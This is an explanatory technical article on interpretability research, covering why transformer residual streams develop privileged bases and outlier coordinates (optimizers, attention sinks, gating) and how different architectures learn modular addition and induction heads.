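Interpretation would be much easier if each number in the residual stream had its own meaning. A *privileged basis* is a coordinate system whose axes are more likely than random directions to carry meaning. We can often tell from the architecture alone whether a space of activations should have a privileged basis.

### What a rotation leaves unchanged

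The argument uses symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's output the same on every input. If we can rotate a space of activations in any way and adjust the weights to compensate, its axes are no different from any other set of perpendicular directions, so we have no reason to expect features to line up with them.

The residual stream has this symmetry. Take any rotation matrix $R$, which satisfies $R^\top R=I$. Rotate everything that blocks write to the stream, and undo the rotation wherever they read from it:

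$$W_{\text{write}}\to R\,W_{\text{write}},\qquad W_{\text{read}}\to W_{\text{read}}\,R^\top$$

The matrices $W_E$, $W_O$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ write to the residual stream, and $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_U$ read from it. Suppose we replace each writing matrix $W_{\text{write}}$ with $RW_{\text{write}}$ and each reading matrix $W_{\text{read}}$ with $W_{\text{read}}R^\top$, where $R$ is orthogonal. The state $x$ becomes $Rx$, but each reading matrix still produces $W_{\text{read}}R^\top Rx=W_{\text{read}}x$. The model's predictions therefore stay the same, even though every number in the stream may change.

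The hidden units of an MLP can't be rotated in the same way, because the function $g$ acts on each one separately. Rotating them without changing the network's output would require $g(Rz)=R\,g(z)$. Suppose $z=(1,-1)$ and $R$ turns vectors by 45 degrees. Applying ReLU first gives $(1,0)$, which rotates to about $(0.71,0.71)$. Rotating first gives about $(1.41,0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. With ReLU, the only changes that work are reordering the neurons and multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number while dividing its output weights by the same number. With GELU, the rescaling is not exact.

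Normalization changes this argument only slightly. Without it, any invertible matrix could replace $R$. RMSNorm divides by a quantity proportional to the vector's length, which rotations preserve but other matrices generally don't. The per-coordinate scale $\gamma$ makes no difference, since the next weight matrix can absorb it. Full layer normalization also subtracts the mean, which removes the part of the vector along $(1,1,\dots,1)$. That direction lies at the same angle to every axis, so removing it favours none of them.

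The theory therefore predicts that meaning should align with MLP neurons and not with residual coordinates. It does not predict how readable the neurons will be in practice. For trained networks, the prediction also assumes that training preserves the symmetry. Plain gradient descent does this if the starting weights come from a distribution that is the same in every direction. Each training run is then as likely as the same run with its residual stream rotated.

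### Changing only the activation function

Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, tested the part of the prediction about hidden units. The experiments compared two versions of tanh in autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it:

$$f_{\text{standard}}(x)=\sum_i\tanh(x_i)\,e_i,\qquad f_{\text{isotropic}}(x)=\tanh(\lVert x\rVert)\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

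Here $e_i$ is the unit vector along axis $i$. The standard version squashes each coordinate separately, while the isotropic version squashes the vector's length and keeps its direction. They give the same result along the axes but differ elsewhere. For example, the standard version turns $(3,1)$ into about $(1.00,0.76)$, rotating it towards the diagonal, while the isotropic version turns it into about $(0.95,0.32)$.

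Bird also removed other sources of special directions. The rest of the network used components that treat all directions alike, and the task was reconstruction because classification labels would have introduced their own axes.

With the standard function, the representations tended to collapse into discrete clusters arranged around the axes, while with the isotropic function they stayed continuous. A similar comparison with variants of leaky ReLU, whose shape is quite different from that of tanh, gave broadly similar results. Bird also cites earlier experiments in which rotating the directions along which the activation function acts moved the clusters with them.

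Since only the activation function changed, this is good evidence that architecture can create axis-aligned structure that the data don't require. But the networks were small autoencoders, and a discrete cluster isn't necessarily a concept a person would recognize. Preliminary results also linked the clustering to higher reconstruction error, so structure that helps an analyst might reduce accuracy.

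### Residual coordinates stand out anyway

The other half of the prediction fails. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, certain residual coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 residual dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had outliers, defined as values above 6 or below −6. A feature along a random direction would contribute only about $1/\sqrt{1280}$, or 3%, of its size to each coordinate.

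To measure this without choosing a threshold, they used *kurtosis*:

$$\text{Kurt}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(x_i-\mu)^4]}{\big(\mathbb{E}[(x_i-\mu)^2]\big)^2}$$

where the averages run over the coordinates of one activation vector and $\mu$ is their mean. The coordinates of a random direction follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with a single nonzero coordinate has a kurtosis close to its number of dimensions. Some papers subtract 3 and report *excess kurtosis*, so that a bell curve scores zero. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, but after a random rotation of the same activations it was almost exactly 3.

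High kurtosis is evidence that the axes are special, but not that they carry meaning. The same coordinates tend to be large whatever the input, and Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) suspect in *From Attention to Activation* that these coordinates don't correspond to any meaningful feature. Low kurtosis doesn't rule out meaningful axes either, because features could line up with the axes and still produce a bell curve.

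Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes one at a time. They replaced layer normalization with an RMSNorm that has one learned scale for the whole vector, so it works the same way in every rotated basis. The outliers remained and, if anything, became more extreme.

Numerical precision was another possible explanation for the special axes. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so it might help to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss. Models trained with fixed random rotations wherever a block reads from or writes to the residual stream also matched the ordinary model's loss, so the model doesn't need special axes to perform well.

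The outliers seem to arise when many layers share the same axes. When all the blocks in these models shared one rotation, kurtosis in the stream itself fell to 3, but the outliers reappeared in the rotated coordinates that the blocks worked in. When every read and write had its own rotation, only small traces of the outliers remained.

By elimination, Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, the optimizer that most language models used. Adam changes weight $i$ by

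$$\Delta\theta_i=-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and $\hat m_i$ and $\hat v_i$ are running averages of that weight's gradient and squared gradient. On the first step, the fraction is just the sign of the gradient. If the gradient is $(0.8,0.6)$, Adam steps against $(1,1)$. If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient becomes $(1,0)$, Adam steps directly against it. Gradient descent takes the same step either way.

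Adam's sensitivity to the choice of coordinates can change the solution itself, not only the coordinates in which it appears. In DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett's *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025), Adam could learn curved boundaries between two classes, but small rotations of the data made it learn a straight boundary that was worse than gradient descent's. Rotations matter less in other problems. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), a rotation changed the matrix that Adam fitted by about a third of its size but had no systematic effect on how well Adam recovered the target.

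### Replacing Adam

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested the optimizer's effect directly. They trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories, using either Adam or stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. They chose a small model because SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They don't know how Adam's per-weight scaling causes features to line up with the axes.

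Kaul and colleagues found the same pattern in a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which also scales each weight's update separately), and 3 to 5 with gradient descent. They then built OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's averages in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the resulting step back. With OrthoAdam, kurtosis was 3.0 and perplexity was nearly the same as with Adam. All these runs used a single-scale RMSNorm and a modified softmax, both of which also affected the results.

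A larger test used Muon, a newer optimizer that works on whole weight matrices. It factorizes a gradient matrix as $G=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain perpendicular directions and $\Sigma$ contains their strengths, and then sets all the strengths to one:

$$U\Sigma V^\top\;\mapsto\;UV^\top$$

Rotating the gradient to $RG$ turns Muon's step into $RUV^\top$, so Muon treats all directions alike. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each.

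| Optimizer | Change to the architecture | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | None | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | None | 1,575 |
| Muon throughout | None | 361 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | Embedding projection | 703 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | Single-scale RMSNorm | 67 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | Both | 0.04 |

The embedding projection adds one learned matrix after the embedding and another before the unembedding, which separates the axes Adam uses in the embedding and unembedding from those of the residual stream. Before compression, all six models had similar average benchmark scores, between 40.0 and 41.8. With both changes, the outliers also did not appear over a trillion tokens of training.

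Changing the optimizer was therefore not enough in this model. Elhage and colleagues had ruled out layer normalization as the cause because the outliers remained without its per-coordinate scales. But that showed only that the scales weren't necessary, since Adam could produce outliers without them. The effect of the scales becomes visible with an optimizer that treats directions more evenly. Kaul and colleagues also found this when training with OrthoAdam, where giving RMSNorm a separate scale for each coordinate raised kurtosis from 3 to 381.

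Park and colleagues' two changes to the architecture affect which of many equivalent weight settings training finds, just as writing each weight as a product changed the result of gradient descent. They don't affect which functions the model can express, because neighbouring matrices can absorb both changes.

Models trained with Muon may well have outliers too. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) reports that every leading language model with a disclosed optimizer used a variant of Adam or Muon, and that those trained with Muon also used AdamW for some parameters. Switching optimizers late in training may not help much either. A reader of Caples and Neuhaus's post guessed that an Adam-trained model would keep its privileged basis under gradient descent, since nothing in gradient descent would remove it. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon and Adam for fine-tuning and found only small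 differences in kurtosis, with neither optimizer consistently higher.

### Attention that has to go somewhere

Some of the largest values come instead from the softmax in the attention heads. Because attention weights add up to one, a head with nothing to copy works best when it attends to a token that contributes almost nothing, as in the earlier example of names in computer code. Kaul and colleagues report that in GPT-2 Medium the first token receives 52% of all attention, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*.

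The first token is a convenient choice because every later position can see it. When Kaul and colleagues let the first ten tokens all see one another, the fifth became the sink instead. They also trained a model with a softmax that has an extra 1 in the denominator:

$$a_j=\frac{\exp(s_j)}{1+\sum_k\exp(s_k)}$$

When three tokens each score −3, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.33. The modified version gives each about 0.04, so the head can add almost nothing to the output. With everything else held fixed, this change to the architecture cut the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4% without hurting the model's performance.

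Attention sinks often coincide with *massive activations*, which are values thousands of times larger than normal in a few coordinates of a few tokens. In GPT-2 they are always in coordinates 138, 378 and 447, according to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026). Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how they arise in Llama and Qwen models:

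1. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every text. This pushes its state towards a particular direction.
2. One or two early MLP blocks respond to that direction by writing enormous values to a few coordinates.
3. Later blocks add only small amounts to those coordinates, so the residual stream carries the values through most of the network.
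4. Near the end, one or more blocks write similar values with the opposite sign and cancel them.

Punctuation and line breaks can also produce massive activations, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves. In all seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in the first position, so the word itself hardly matters there.

Normalization then makes these tokens' vectors nearly identical. RMSNorm (with $\gamma=1$) turns $(3000,2,-1,1)$ into about $(2,0.001,-0.001,0.001)$, and $(3000,-4,3,2)$ into almost the same vector. Later heads therefore receive a nearly constant input from the sink and can learn queries that reliably match it. Sun and colleagues compare massive activations to extra parameters stored in the residual stream.

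Kaul and colleagues' main experiment helps separate the effects of softmax and Adam. The figures are for the GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters and a single-scale RMSNorm, trained for longer than in the earlier comparison.

| Softmax | Optimizer | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 515 | 142 |
| Modified | Adam | 175 | 144 |
| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 |
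| Modified | OrthoAdam | 10 | 7 |

Changing the softmax mostly affected the first token, while changing the optimizer mostly affected the other tokens. This division didn't hold in a Llama-style model of the same size, where switching the optimizer to OrthoAdam had almost no effect unless the softmax was changed too.

The third row is also hard to reconcile with the symmetry argument. A sink may need a large, constant vector, but that vector could point in any direction, and under OrthoAdam it should have no tendency to align with the axes. Park and colleagues' outlier-free model used ordinary softmax and still had sinks, so sinks don't always produce axis-aligned outliers. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell why sinks produce them in some models and not in others.

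Sun and colleagues separated sinks from massive activations more directly by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters. In the standard model, the largest activation was 3,818, and the sink ratio (roughly, the share of heads that attend heavily to the first token) was 46%. Normalizing each block's output as well as its input cut the largest activation to 520, but the sink ratio was still 45%. Replacing normalization with a function that squashes each coordinate separately cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink ratio to 61%. Both changes slightly improved perplexity.

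The training objective also affects attention sinks. When the loss counted only predictions with a long stretch of text before them, the sink ratio fell to 13% with no change in perplexity. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby text is enough. The largest activation rose tenfold in the same run, which is further evidence that sinks and large activations can vary independently.

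Softmax attention still seems to be the usual cause of massive activations. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that combine softmax attention with linear attention, which has no softmax and uses less compute. In models with few softmax layers, isolated spikes appeared just before those layers. In models with more of them, the spikes merged into the long plateau seen in ordinary transformers. The spikes and plateau appeared only in sink tokens.

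*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outliers also let the model control the strength of its other features by enlarging RMSNorm's divisor. Adding a learned scale for each coordinate before the normalization gave a 24.6-billion-parameter model another way to do this. No single coordinate was then persistently large, and the peak activation fell from 1,960 to 988. This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' finding that models can work without massive activations if the architecture offers a substitute.

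### Gated attention

If sinks exist because heads can't turn themselves off, an explicit switch should remove them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added one. Let $o_i$ be a head's weighted sum of value vectors at position $i$, before the output matrix $W_O$. The gate multiplies it by numbers between 0 and 1:

$$o_i\;\to\;\sigma\big(W_g\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i)\big)\odot o_i$$

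Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Several versions were tested in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks.

| Gate | Attention to first token | Average peak activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| One value per coordinate | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
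| One value per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Applied to the value vectors instead | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

Two gates that didn't fully remove the attention sink support the explanation. The sink remained with a gate that can't go below 0.5, which can't shut off a head's output. A gate on the value vectors nearly eliminated massive activations but left much of the sink, because it depends on the token a head reads from, not on the position that receives the result. The first gate added 201 million parameters, but these don't explain its better predictions, since adding 400 million parameters as extra experts lowered perplexity only to 5.96.

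Gating also helped with long texts. Qiu and colleagues extended models trained on 32,000-token texts to handle 128,000 tokens. At that length, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-context benchmark and the ungated one scored 31.7, although they had been nearly equal at 32,000 tokens before the extension. One possible reason is that the extension disrupts the pattern of attention scores that sinks depend on.

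A gate makes it easier to tell when an attention head is inactive. Without a gate, a head may put most of its attention on the first token while copying almost nothing from it, so an attention map can misrepresent what the head contributes.

The choice of gate also affects which coordinates could carry meaning. In an ordinary head, we can apply any invertible matrix to the value vectors and undo it in $W_O$, so their coordinates have no special status. A single gate value per head preserves this symmetry, but a separate value for each coordinate breaks it, as an activation function does in an MLP. The symmetry argument then predicts that features may line up with the head's coordinates. Qiu and colleagues compared the two gates on performance and sinks, which doesn't test this prediction.

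## Whether different architectures find the same algorithm

Rotating a layer's coordinates changes the values of its activations but not what the network computes. Two architectures could differ more deeply, by reaching the same answers through different steps. To find out whether they do, researchers need a task simple enough that they can trace every step. Most have used modular addition, in which a network receives two whole numbers between 0 and $p-1$ and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by $p$. People do this with $p=12$ when they work out that three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

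### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with $p=113$ on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They then recovered its algorithm from the weights. The network places each number on several circles and adds two numbers by adding their angles:

$$
\begin{aligned}
a&\;\to\;(\cos w_ka,\ \sin w_ka),\qquad w_k=2\pi k/p\\
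\cos w_k(a+b)&=\cos w_ka\,\cos w_kb-\sin w_ka\,\sin w_kb\\
\sin w_k(a+b)&=\sin w_ka\,\cos w_kb+\cos w_ka\,\sin w_kb\\
\text{score}(c)&=\sum_k\cos w_k(a+b-c)
\end{aligned}
$$

The whole number $k$ is the *frequency*, or how many times the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ wind around the circle. The attention and MLP blocks compute the second and third lines. The output weights then give each candidate answer $c$ a score. The correct answer scores highest because its angle is a whole number of turns.

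For a small example, take $p=5$ and add 3 and 4. With $k=1$, neighbouring numbers are 72 degrees apart, so 3 is at 216 degrees, the point $(-0.81,-0.59)$, and 4 is at 288 degrees, the point $(0.31,-0.95)$. The formulas give

$$
\begin{aligned}
\cos w(a+b)&=(-0.81)(0.31)-(-0.59)(-0.95)\approx-0.81\\
\sin w(a+b)&=(-0.59)(0.31)+(-0.81)(-0.95)\approx0.59
\end{aligned}
$$

The point $(-0.81,0.59)$ is at 144 degrees, the position of 2, and 7 does leave a remainder of 2. The scores for all five candidates are:

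| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to rank the correct answer first, but adding a second makes its lead much larger. Extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is large. With $p=113$ and only the frequency $k=1$, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

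Removing these five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Replacing the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines also lowered the loss on unseen pairs, so the explanation seems to match the network's computation as well as its answers.

Which frequencies a network uses depends on its starting weights. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network without attention, using $p=23$ and 512 neurons. Each neuron settled on a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. The paper proves, for a simplified version of the network, that frequencies compete within each neuron and that the one that starts out large and has well-aligned phases (offsets around the circle) wins. A different random seed would therefore give individual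 neurons different frequencies but leave the method the same.

### Clock and Pizza

The formulas for adding angles multiply a number that depends on $a$ by a number that depends on $b$. Attention can do this, because its weights depend on the tokens and multiply the vectors it copies. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, tested what networks learn when attention can't multiply. They replaced each head's matrix of attention weights $M$ with

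$$M'=\alpha M+(1-\alpha)J$$

where every entry of $J$ is 1. With $\alpha=1$ attention works as usual. With $\alpha=0$ it is uniform, so a head gives every position the same weight whatever the tokens are.

With $p=59$, networks with ordinary attention appeared to add angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the *Clock* algorithm. Networks with uniform attention instead appeared to use the *Pizza* algorithm, which starts by averaging the two points on the circle. The table applies both algorithms, with $p=5$ and $k=1$, to three sums whose answer is 2.

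| Sum | Direction of midpoint | Distance of midpoint from centre | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 72° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 | 252° | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0 + 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |

The three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, because 72 and 252 degrees are opposite directions. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only needs to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do so by doubling the angle, since 144 and 504 degrees are the same direction. ReLU neurons can double an angle approximately, using

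$$|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t,\qquad |x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

For one frequency, the two algorithms then give these scores:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Clock:}&\quad \cos w_k(a+b-c)\\
\text{Pizza:}&\quad \left|\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w_k(a+b-c)
\end{aligned}
$$

The extra factor makes Pizza unreliable when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite on the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre. Using several frequencies helps, since numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a network with uniform attention, its accuracy was 33%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91%, and that of a network with ordinary attention was 100%.

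Two measurements classify the networks automatically. *Distance irrelevance* is low if the correct answer's score depends mainly on $a-b$, as it does in Pizza. It was 0.17 for the network with uniform attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. *Gradient symmetricity* is close to 100% if small changes to the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ have the same effect on the scores, as they do when a network simply adds the two embeddings. It was 99% with uniform attention and 33% with ordinary attention.

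As $\alpha$ increased, networks switched from Pizza to Clock over a narrow range. Wider networks switched at a higher $\alpha$, perhaps because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. All the networks in this comparison had perfect accuracy on held-out pairs. At a fixed width, the experiment varied only one number in the attention formula, so it looked like a clear case of architecture determining which of two equally accurate algorithms a network learns.

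Many other networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out the algorithms these networks used.

### Whether the Clock occurs in practice

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that the two kinds of attention lead to different algorithms. They collected all the neurons that share a frequency $f$ and studied their activity as a group. Before the ReLU, the input to each neuron in the first MLP layer closely fits

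$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi^L)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi^R),\qquad \theta_a=2\pi fa/p$$

where $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ are the neuron's phases for the two numbers. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the inputs to the whole group depend on only two quantities, $\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b$. These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so the points fill a disc, as in Pizza. If the two phases vary independently, the inputs depend on the coordinates of both original points, which form a torus (the surface of a doughnut). A Clock network would already have added the angles by this stage, so its points would lie on a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the neurons fit the formula and the phases for $a$ and $b$ follow the same distribution.

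They first examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one classed as Clock and one as Pizza. In both, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group, and the points formed a disc. The supposed Clock network also responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of Pizza.

They then trained hundreds of networks with four designs: uniform attention, ordinary attention, an MLP that receives the sum of the two embeddings, and an MLP that receives the embeddings side by side. For each neuron, they recorded the pair $(a,b)$ that activated it most. After rescaling for frequency, a neuron with equal phases should respond most when $a=b$. In both attention designs, most neurons responded most at or near $a=b$. On a statistical measure of the distance between distributions, the two attention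 designs were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while each was 0.17 to 0.20 from the side-by-side MLP.

Counting the holes in each shape gave a similar result. This method can tell the shapes apart because a disc has no loops, a circle has one and a torus has two. Both attention designs usually had discs in the first layer and discs or circles later, whereas the side-by-side MLP went from a torus to a circle.

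This is good evidence that ordinary attention does not finish adding the angles before the MLP. The claim that both designs use the same algorithm is less convincing. Gradient symmetricity still partly separates them in the new networks. The distance between them is 0.77 on the same kind of statistical measure, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 between each of them and the side-by-side MLP. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also had a component that depends on $a+b$ as a whole, which requires multiplication. The two designs had different learning rates and weight decay, so these differences may not come from attention alone.

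Clock and Pizza are still different procedures, but trained networks do not divide neatly between them. Both designs share a representation, and ordinary attention seems to move some neurons from it towards multiplication.

Whether two networks use the same algorithm also depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes all these networks as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each neuron is active only when the answer belongs to a certain set of numbers, and combining the sets for several frequencies leaves one answer. This description covers MLPs and both kinds of transformer, but it omits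 details that an analyst may need. For example, it does not predict which pairs will get low scores, although the formula for Pizza does.

Architecture has a clearer effect on the number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that an MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding uses every possible frequency, or 29 for $p=59$. Adding a trainable embedding or another hidden layer results in far fewer frequencies, and their number grows only with the logarithm of $p$. They also prove that a few frequencies are enough. For $p=113$, four random frequencies give at least an even chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other by a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus of one million, 12 are enough. Networks that use fewer frequencies have fewer groups of neurons for an analyst to trace.

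### Changing how soon a network generalizes

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied soon fit all its training pairs but kept failing on other pairs for about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Its accuracy on those pairs then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization *grokking*. They soon found it in other kinds of networks too, according to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), although some had suspected that the transformer architecture caused it.

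Nanda and colleagues found that the circular structure grows gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs is still low. Accuracy improves suddenly later, when weight decay removes the memorized answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes Varma and colleagues' explanation that a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit compete, and weight decay favours the more efficient one. It also cites Liu and colleagues, who could produce or eliminate grokking by changing the size of the starting weights. The delay before the network generalizes therefore depends strongly on the optimizer and the starting weights.

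Singh and colleagues tested how the position of layer normalization affects the delay before generalization. They used a one-layer transformer with $p=113$ and trained each version with five random seeds. Normalizing only the MLP's input gave the fastest generalization, followed by normalizing the inputs to both the attention and MLP blocks. Normalizing only the attention input was slightly faster than using no normalization. How quickly a network fit its training data did not predict how soon it generalized.

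Further experiments tested the parts of attention separately. Normalizing only the inputs to the values made the network generalize much sooner, but normalizing only the inputs to the queries and keys prevented it from generalizing within 10,000 epochs.

Singh and colleagues suggest that normalizing the MLP's input helps because it discourages a shortcut based on vector length. When they rescaled every MLP input to length 1 in the network without normalization, the training loss rose sharply while the network was memorizing but less as it generalized, so memorization apparently relied on length as well as direction. Normalization removes most of the length information. The lengths of queries and keys have a different role, which is to control how sharply a head concentrates its attention. With normalized queries and keys, attention became more concentrated, although the task requires information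 from both numbers.

All four versions in the main comparison ended with periodic embeddings like those Nanda and colleagues had found, so layer normalization changed how soon the networks reached this kind of solution but not whether they reached it. The test covered only the embeddings, though, and could not have detected a switch between Clock and Pizza, because both start by placing numbers on circles.

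An architectural change may affect only how soon a network finds a solution, but if training time is limited, the network can still end up with a different one. If training stops when one design has generalized and the other is still memorizing, an analyst would find circular addition in the first network and mostly memorized answers in the second, even if both would eventually have learned the same algorithm. This may have happened with the version that normalizes queries and keys, since 10,000 epochs is too few to tell a long delay from a permanent failure. Singh and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate or stronger weight decay made networks generalize sooner, so optimizer settings can have much the same effect as architecture.

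### Induction heads

Language models learn a well-studied algorithm for continuing repeated text. If a text contains "Anna Oslo" and later "Anna" again, an *induction head* attends from the second "Anna" back to "Oslo" and raises the score of "Oslo" as the next word. This works for any pair of words, including pairs that never occurred in training.

This normally takes two layers. In a one-layer model, the key at "Oslo" contains information about that word and its position but not about the word before it, so the query from the second "Anna" has nothing to match. In a two-layer model, a first-layer head can copy information about "Anna" into the residual stream at "Oslo". The induction head in the second layer can then match its query to that information and copy "Oslo".

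*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) found that models with more than one layer form induction heads abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. *In-context learning*, the use of earlier text to improve predictions, increases at the same time. Measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, it rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed little in-context learning.

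To test the connection, they changed the architecture so that a single layer would be enough. In each head $h$, a *smeared key* mixes the key at position $j$ with the one before it:

$$k_j^h\;\to\;\sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is a trainable number between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.1, and the query from the second "Anna" has a score of 10 with the original key for "Anna" and zero with all the others. After smearing, the score is 9 at "Oslo" and 1 at the first "Anna", so nearly all the attention goes to "Oslo".

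With smeared keys, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. Smearing gave one-layer models the expressive power to implement an algorithm they otherwise couldn't. Deeper models could already implement it, so smearing affected how soon they learned it.

Olsson and colleagues also deleted induction heads from small attention-only models, and almost all in-context learning disappeared. They are more cautious about attributing in-context learning to induction heads in large models, where other mechanisms may contribute.

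The data also affect when induction heads appear. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simplified transformer, the time until one appears grows with the square of the context length.

### The same steps in other designs

Many newer models combine ordinary attention with layers that need less computation. Some of these layers are *recurrent*, meaning they keep a running memory, as an LSTM does. Others attend only to a short window of recent tokens. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the steps of induction in such hybrids. They disrupted the step that carries information from "Anna" to "Oslo", then restored only the keys that a later attention layer computes at "Oslo". This recovered 98% to 100% of the lost performance in most of the models, including the released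 Qwen3.5-4B, and 83% in a recurrent hybrid with 318 million parameters. The hybrids therefore use the same steps as a transformer, though a different kind of layer often performs the first.

Architecture affected the timing here too. Recurrent hybrids developed the steps earlier than a comparable transformer, and models with a narrow attention window developed them earlier than models with a wide one.

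In small experimental models, architecture could also change the algorithm. When Cheng and colleagues strengthened the recurrent memory, the models still recalled the right word, but they carried little information from one token to the next. The recurrent layer supplied the answer from its own memory instead. A test of recall alone would not have detected the change.

Some designs may also affect where induction heads form. In *multi-head latent attention*, a layer computes its keys and values from one small shared vector. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found five induction heads in a model of this kind, all in layer 12, and suggests that the shared vector makes it efficient for them to form together. This explanation is a guess, because the study had no matching model with ordinary attention for comparison.

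### Short convolutions

Several recent designs extend the idea of smeared keys. A *short convolution* adds information from the last few tokens to each position. The *Canon layers* that Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, introduced use four tokens:

$$h_t\;\to\;h_t+\sum_{i=0}^{3}w_i\odot h_{t-i}$$

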